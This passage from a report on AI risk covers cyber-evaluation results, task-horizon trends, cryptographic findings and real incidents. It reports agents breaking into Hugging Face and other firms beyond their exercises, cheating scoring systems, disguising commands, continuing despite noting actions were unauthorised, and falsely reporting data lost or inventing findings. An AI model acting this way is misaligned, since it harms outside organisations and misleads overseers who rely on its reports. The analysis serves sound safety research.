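| Route in | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete successes | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

The table doesn't show an exact rate of progress because the ranges differ and the models come from different companies. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct because that model was tested on the same network as its successors. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the newer model would never fail. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

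Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on such a network would be. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection was running on the machines, but no security staff or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the company's outer machines.

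Other conditions may have made the test harder. The range had no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old software that many companies keep. AISI thought a bigger budget, better scaffolding or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The range also left out cloud services, which most organisations use, so success on it doesn't translate directly into success against a typical company.

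The low cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, an attacker whose agent succeeded only once in ten attempts would pay $1,680 per success, provided that nobody blocked further attempts after a failure.

Tests on real products show clearer limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Astra scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the categories are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Before the release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level it defines by the ability to attack well-protected real systems without human help.

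### Why a small gain in reliability matters

When a task has many steps, a modest gain in reliability at each step can produce a large jump in the final result. The difference between the older model's complete failure on Zero Energy and its successors' perfect record may therefore overstate how much the models improved.

Suppose an agent has to get every step of a task right, and success on one step doesn't affect its chance of success on the others. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it will complete the task about 82% of the time.

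If all 32 steps in the April test had been equally difficult, three successes in ten attempts would correspond to a reliability of about 96% per step. Increasing that to 99% would raise the success rate from 30% to 72%. The steps actually varied in difficulty, so this is only an illustration.

An agent can also notice a mistake and try again. The table shows the chance of completing 20 steps under different assumptions. In each case, a second try at a step has the same 95% chance of success as the first.

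| Reliability and error correction | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% per step, no second try | 36% |
| 99% per step, no second try | 82% |
| 95% per step, one second try after every error | 95% |
| 95% per step, but the agent notices only half its errors | 59% |
| 95% per step, one second try, but each first error has a 30% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack | 71% |
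| 95% per step, no second try within a run, but three complete runs | 74% chance that at least one succeeds |

With one retry, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). This explains the jump from 36% to 95%. The calculation assumes the two failures are independent. If the agent failed because it didn't know something, it may well fail again for the same reason, and a retry can't undo a mistake such as deleting the only copy of a file.

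Agents seem to be getting better at recovering from their mistakes. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. One of Irregular's tests requires a model to plan a whole attack, adapt and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

Compounding errors matter for accidents as well as attacks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes still fails on almost one in five 20-step jobs. Most such failures may only waste time, but if nobody checks the work, some could damage the systems the agent has access to.

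### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

For example, suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 70% of those that take an hour, 50% of those that take four hours, and 20% of those that take sixteen. Its time horizon is four hours, because it completes half the tasks of that length. The model itself might take ten minutes or all night to finish a four-hour task.

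The 50% threshold is generous. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. At about the same time, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A business wouldn't trust its accounts to an agent that failed half the time, but an attacker who can easily try again might accept that failure rate.

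In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

AISI makes similar estimates for hacking, but with a stricter threshold of 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models beat that trend. For the February estimate, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so a typical run would have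 counted as a failure under that limit.

Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

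This weakness probably limits hacking less than it limits research. An agent trying to break into a system usually finds out at once whether it has succeeded, so it can learn from each attempt. Choosing whom to blackmail or how to negotiate a ransom takes more judgement, but criminals can do that themselves.

Horizons are also becoming expensive to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons grew tenfold from 27 hours, the same exercise with 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours. The results would matter most by then, but researchers may have to rely more on extrapolation.

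### Weaknesses in cryptography

Besides testing their models in simulated cyber ranges, companies have used them to look for weaknesses in the real mathematics that protects data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two improved attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

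A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed (Anthropic, 2026), so fixing one company's program wouldn't remove them. Organisations have to move to different algorithms.

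The American post-quantum standards are already available as suitable replacements. They are meant to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics, and aren't affected by the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to these standards in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they haven't named the algorithms and won't publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much computing an attack would need, or how much of the work the models did without help from expert researchers.

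The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American government notices from 2 December that gave different impressions of the danger. Three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while in the other the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be right if, for example, an attack were practical only for a rich state with a few valuable targets, but the published information doesn't show whether that is the case.

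These findings matter mostly for the worst case. Many unrelated organisations depend on the same few algorithms, so a practical attack on one algorithm could expose many systems at once, which no single deepfake could do. The early warning also makes that outcome less likely, because defenders can start switching to other algorithms before anyone publishes an attack. How much time they have is uncertain, because other laboratories may find the same weaknesses.

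### Help with laboratory work

Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 statement of research priorities reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse. People can also consistently bypass the models' safeguards. Neither finding shows whether a model could help someone who has never worked in a laboratory carry out the work.

Uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In a randomised trial, two groups of beginners do the same safe laboratory tasks. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use AI. The difference between their results is a measure of marginal risk.

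*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of this kind in which 153 people attempted a series of tasks chosen to represent the skills needed for work with viruses. The main sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't statistically significant either. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

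That result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But only a handful of people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Models have also improved a lot since then, and the result may not hold for a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult stage.

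Companies have been more cautious than this trial alone would justify. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices who wanted to make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than demonstrating one, but a company may still reasonably act on it when the possible harm is a pandemic.

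Such safeguards are harder to maintain in open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI reported a test of one approach, which removes dangerous material from the data used to train protein models. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but someone who downloaded the model might be able to undo its effect with further training.

### Defenders and other obstacles

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that we can learn much from them about the next five years. Real companies have security staff who may notice an intruder. Criminals also have to choose targets, avoid arrest and turn access into money. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practice, and a chatbot can't provide all of those.

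The tests give some support to this objection. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alarms. In the 20-step example, the success rate fell from 95% to 71% when the first error at each step had a 30% chance of alerting a defender. A better defence could lower it much further. But an agent might learn to set off fewer alarms, though it would then probably take longer.

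Until recently, evidence from actual attacks supported the sceptic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This suggested that finding flaws wasn't attackers' main obstacle.

Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers therefore don't need to build the scaffolding themselves or have a large budget.

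According to the same statement, attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, which supports the sceptic's case. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. So far, criminals seem to be using agents mainly to do familiar things more often, rather than to do original research like that seen on Zero Energy.

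Familiar attacks can still do a lot of damage because many real targets are less secure than a test range hardened by experts. When models got into real systems during evaluations in the summer, most used basic means such as exposed passwords. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a hospital has to make sure an automatic repair won't switch off something it needs, while an attacker has little reason to care about disrupting the hospital.

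The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try as well as on how often they succeed. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, there will be ten break-ins. If better models raise the success rate to 10%, there will be 100. If the low cost also raises the number of attempts to 10,000, there will be 1,000. A capability evaluation can help estimate the success rate, but estimating the number of attempts requires records of real attacks. Those records are growing quickly for hacking, but there are so few attempts involving biological weapons that even an excellent laboratory trial would leave the yearly risk highly uncertain.

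## Real incidents involving general-purpose models and agents

Most records of real attacks come from the companies that make the models, and some come from victims, security firms and governments. These records help estimate how many people general-purpose AI is harming now and how much it adds to what hackers could already do. They are of little use for estimating how bad the worst case could be, because it has not happened.

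### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or one target in six if that means about five.

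Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the person worked for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples was only about 3% to 5%. But the attack would not have happened without that human work, so the percentages are a better measure of how much labour the group saved than of how independent Claude was.

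Claude also made the group's work harder, because the operators had to check everything it reported. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

Anthropic reported that Claude had extracted user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. The group also seemed to have passed its access on to other teams, so the damage may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic named no victims and gave no figure for losses.

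Some outside security specialists were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders or check the story, they complained. They also asked why Chinese spies, who presumably wanted secrecy, would run such a conspicuous operation through an American company's service when they could have used one of many Chinese models. These are fair questions, but they cast more doubt on the attribution to China than on the attack itself. Anthropic's logs are good evidence of what Claude did but much weaker evidence of who was giving the instructions. The company also had a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should make more use of AI.

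### Attacks reported in 2026

Anthropic has since reported that it banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. After studying them, it concluded that the most dangerous users were now distinguished by orchestration, meaning how well they got AI to carry out many steps of an attack together, and no longer by technical skill. Some of the account owners may not have harmed anyone.

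Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The news site CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Other cases involved surveillance, fraud, influence campaigns and research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic warned, as quoted by WDBO, that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to calculate an average or a total.

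According to CyberScoop, the report also concludes that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If so, AI adds a great deal of risk, because criminals far outnumber state hacking teams. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Britain's NCSC in November that AI tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The two may be describing different groups, since the NCSC looked at attacks in general and Anthropic at the most striking ones.

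Other governments have begun to confirm cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. This isn't a reliable success rate, because failed attacks are less likely to be noticed. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments.

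Criminals have also used agents against schools. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a partly automated campaign by 3AM, a group that uses ransomware to lock victims' files until they pay. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) reports that a person was at the keyboard for some parts of the attacks and an agent worked in a loop for others, and calls this the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated.

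In October, CBS News reported a much bigger number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked to" could cover anything from a chatbot correcting the spelling in a ransom note to an agent running the whole attack. Only the agent would have added much to the harm, so the 84% is a poor measure of how much ransomware damage AI causes.

### A deleted database

An agent can also do damage when nobody means any harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about the project. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It then deleted his live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered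 it.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' live databases from those used for testing. One business lost some time and a lot of confidence in the product. People also delete databases by accident, so the marginal risk in this case is modest. The false report that the data was lost was arguably worse than the deletion, because a less persistent customer might have believed it and given up on recovering the data.

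### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents did far more damage without anyone directing them to. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. They were supposed to be doing a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, isolated from the internet. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but assumed in their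 reasoning that the scoring system would also check how they had reached those answers. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's scoring system made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score". Some had written in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but they continued.

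The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. This matters because a malicious change to a popular model could have reached very many people. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

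*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also got into four accounts on four other online services, and used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the main attack. Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

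Nobody has published the total cost. One of the few known figures is Wijk and colleagues' estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI supplied for free. Hugging Face's costs were presumably higher. Its staff also lost time because the safeguards on commercial models blocked many of their requests for help analysing the attack, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

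Some details make the episode look less alarming. Forlini notes that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee pointed out that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud system, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents could apparently have done much more damage. But nobody had designed that restraint as a safeguard or could rely on it, and the same agents kept attacking for days.

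The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier warning signs or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised commands, though always on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

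### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and it disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found another incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

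All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the real internet.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its reasoning recognised that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise.
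- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
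- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. It partly withdrew that explanation in September, after replaying the Mythos 5 run from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued their tasks recklessly. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of the replays.

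The new explanation implies a wider risk, because a wrongly connected test network is easy to fix, whereas a model that explains away signs of real harm could do so in other settings. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging, but the rate is still high, and the newer models may simply have been better at recognising that this test was a simulation.

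Separately from the four incidents, AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Emergency fixes and outages

AI can also cause disruption without being used in an attack. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before administrators could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according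 to TechTarget.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. Only part of the episode seems to count as harm from AI, since the flaws already existed and a criminal might have found them first. But AI did shorten the time everyone had to respond, so administrators had to do a great deal of work in a hurry and some readers lost access to websites they normally used.

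AI's role in the outages of November 2026 is much less clear. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage.

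There may still be an indirect connection. Organisations are rushing to fix flaws that AI has uncovered, and a rushed fix can break something. The American director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on this kind of work. That is one official's account of one outage, and it isn't evidence that the flights were grounded for the same reason.

### Known victims and losses

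The table covers the cases with the fullest public accounts.

| Case | Known victims | Documented damage | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | "A handful" of organisations, names withheld | Credentials and internal data stolen | Unknown |
| Database deletion, July 2025 | One business | Database deleted, then recovered | Unknown, probably small |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hugging Face, account holders on other services, OpenAI | Some private data taken, machines rebuilt | Unknown |
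| Claude break-ins, disclosed July to September 2026 | At least four organisations, plus other systems that ran the malicious package | User data downloaded, records deleted, credentials stolen | Unknown |
| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Users of sites that restricted access | Temporary disruption; no mass attacks reported by 26 October | Unknown |
| Outages, November 2026 | Air passengers and customers of several companies | Severe disruption, with no evidence of an AI attack | Unknown, and mostly not attributable to AI |

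### Small harm or an early warning

One reading of these cases is that agents still do little harm compared with image abuse, and the numbers of known victims support it. British children made 420 reports of suspected sexual fakes of themselves in the first half of 2026, and Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The agent cases in the table involve perhaps a few dozen organisations and systems.

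An attack on one organisation can affect many people. Several hundred rows of user data may describe several hundred people, and a ransomware attack on a school can affect every pupil. But having an email address in a stolen database is usually much less serious than having classmates pass around a fake nude. On present evidence, image abuse harms more people, and probably harms most of them more severely.

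This conclusion is weaker for hacking as a whole, because the table leaves out ordinary criminals who use AI for part of an attack, and they may well account for most of the damage. Agents acting on their own have done little documented harm, but people who hack with AI's help could already be doing a lot. If AI assistance were responsible for even 5% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2025, that would be over $1 billion, though nobody knows the true share.

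On the other reading, the cases are the start of a steep rise. In 2025 people approved each main stage of the espionage campaign, and Claude made up some of its results. By July 2026 hundreds of agents were dividing up the work of an attack that no person had ordered. The confirmed Swiss attacks and the school ransomware followed within months. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

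Part of this apparent rise comes from people looking harder. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's announcement, and the oldest case it found had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A country's "first confirmed" attack may be the first that its investigators knew how to recognise. The laboratory incidents are also poor evidence of a trend, because the models were running without their normal safeguards and both companies have since tightened their controls.

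The British agency's report of a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September is better evidence of a rise, because it concerns criminals rather than laboratory accidents and the agency was already watching for such attacks. A few months of data can't show how long the increase will last.

Both readings could be right, because one concerns the current amount of harm and the other its growth. Suppose that agents currently do $10 million of damage a year, an invented figure. If the damage doubled every two years, it would reach about $57 million a year after five years. If it doubled every six months, it would reach about $10 billion. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, since damage depends on more than ability.

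### What secrecy hides

Many successful attacks are never recorded because the victim doesn't know about them. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in its first three cases but could reach only two, and neither had detected the intrusion. They learned of it because Anthropic, which developed the attacking model, had kept and read the logs and then contacted them. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer won't review logs or notify victims.

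Victims who notice an attack may not know that AI took part. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and enough expertise to recognise an agent, but on 16 July it couldn't tell whose model the agent was using. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after one of its own security alerts. A school or a small clinic would probably have recorded the same attack as an ordinary break-in.

Companies and governments also have reasons to keep quiet about breaches. A bank that admits to one may lose customers or face lawsuits, and a spy agency seldom reveals what it has lost. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders must rely on the company's summary, which changed considerably between July and September.

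Fake images also have hidden victims, but outsiders can count pictures on a public platform, as researchers did with Grok. Almost nobody outside the affected organisations can count intrusions. The known figures therefore probably understate hacking more than public image abuse, though there is no good way to tell by how much.

Secrecy can also make the danger seem greater than it is. AI companies may benefit from a reputation for powerful models, and security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. If either publishes a frightening case without technical evidence, as critics say Anthropic did in 2025, outsiders can't show that the account is overstated.

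Few countries have a system that would correct either error. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. METR wants independent researchers to investigate when agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, it wants them to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that researchers could publish the basic facts sooner by doing a narrower one. These investigations would help most with accidents inside AI companies. They would do much less to reveal attacks by criminals, who have no reason to share their logs.

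## Databases that count both kinds of harm

Where official reporting is missing, several organisations have built databases of AI incidents from press coverage. A deepfake scam and a runaway agent can appear on the same list, but counting entries doesn't show which kind of incident does more harm, because each entry stands for one reported event, whether it harmed one person or 20,000.

### From news story to database entry

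The largest of these databases belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process. A news-tracking service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards the AI-related groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, in which AI led to harm, or hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks for duplicates by comparing the event with the ten most similar ones already in the database. Only 1–3% of AI-related events become entries.

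The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on contributors, most of whom send in an article they happen to have read, and on human editors, who decide whether it describes a distinct incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. It then held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. More than a third of the OECD records described something that hadn't yet done any harm.

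### The OECD totals

The monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to a report by Qiao and colleagues published under the World Internet Conference in November 2026. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 6,900, roughly 50% more than 2025.

Qiao and colleagues warn that more records don't necessarily mean more harm. The OECD switched from older software to language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling its earlier records, so some of the rise after 2024 may come from the new method. The number of entries also depends on how many people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. If use tripled while the harm per use halved, entries would rise by 50% even though AI had become safer to use. According to the front page of the OECD's monitor, incidents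 have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The totals don't show how many records involve deepfakes and how many involve cyberattacks or agents. Qiao and colleagues divide the records by type of harm, such as damage to rights, physical safety or property, so a fake nude and a stolen medical file could both fall under rights. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* comes closer because it sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes that include synthetic media and cyberattacks. But it tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can change even if the harm doesn't.

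The raw total also shrinks a lot once the records are checked. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and a third list called AIAAIC, combining duplicates and removing OECD records in which no harm had occurred or AI hadn't contributed to it. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards at the time.

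### Five deepfake entries for every agent entry

The AI Incident Database gives a clearer split. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the entries added from February to April 2026 by theme and did the same for May to July.

| Theme | February to April | May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
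| **These three together** | 49 (45%) | 64 (43%) |
| **Agents and cyberattacks** | 12 (11%) | 11 (7%) |
| All entries | 109 | 148 |

Over the six months, the three themes in which deepfakes are most common had 113 entries, compared with 23 for agents and cyberattacks, a ratio of about five to one. The themes only roughly match the two risks. For example, political influence includes a chatbot's mistake, in which Grok wrongly called a real video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. But the table also leaves out 12 entries in each period about privacy or misuse of someone's likeness, some of which involved deepfakes.

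Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors were looking for. After seeing reports of fake political videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries from May to July concern Kosovo, as does one of the scams. Without those 15 entries, the three deepfake themes would fall from 43% to 37% of the period's total. Atherton also processed several agent incidents from late July too late to include them in this batch.

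A stricter count gives a lower share. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025. Atherton reports that entry numbers had reached 1,253 by the end of October 2025, so deepfakes made up roughly a quarter of the list.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which looked specifically for agents, catalogued 487 agent-related events disclosed from 2022 through 2026, more than the 296 deepfakes. An agent based on generative AI had acted in 336 of these events, but only 81 of the 336 (24%) involved actual harm. Most demonstrations by researchers and privately reported flaws had shown only that harm was possible. Kumar and colleagues therefore use the 24% to describe their collection, not to estimate how dangerous agents are.

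### What researchers found when they coded the cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made an early attempt to find patterns in such reports. *Generative AI Misuse* examined about 200 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. The most common tactics involved manipulating human likeness, for instance by impersonating a real person. The study came before agents were in wide use, and it covered only deliberate misuse, so it would have excluded cases such as an agent deleting a database by mistake.

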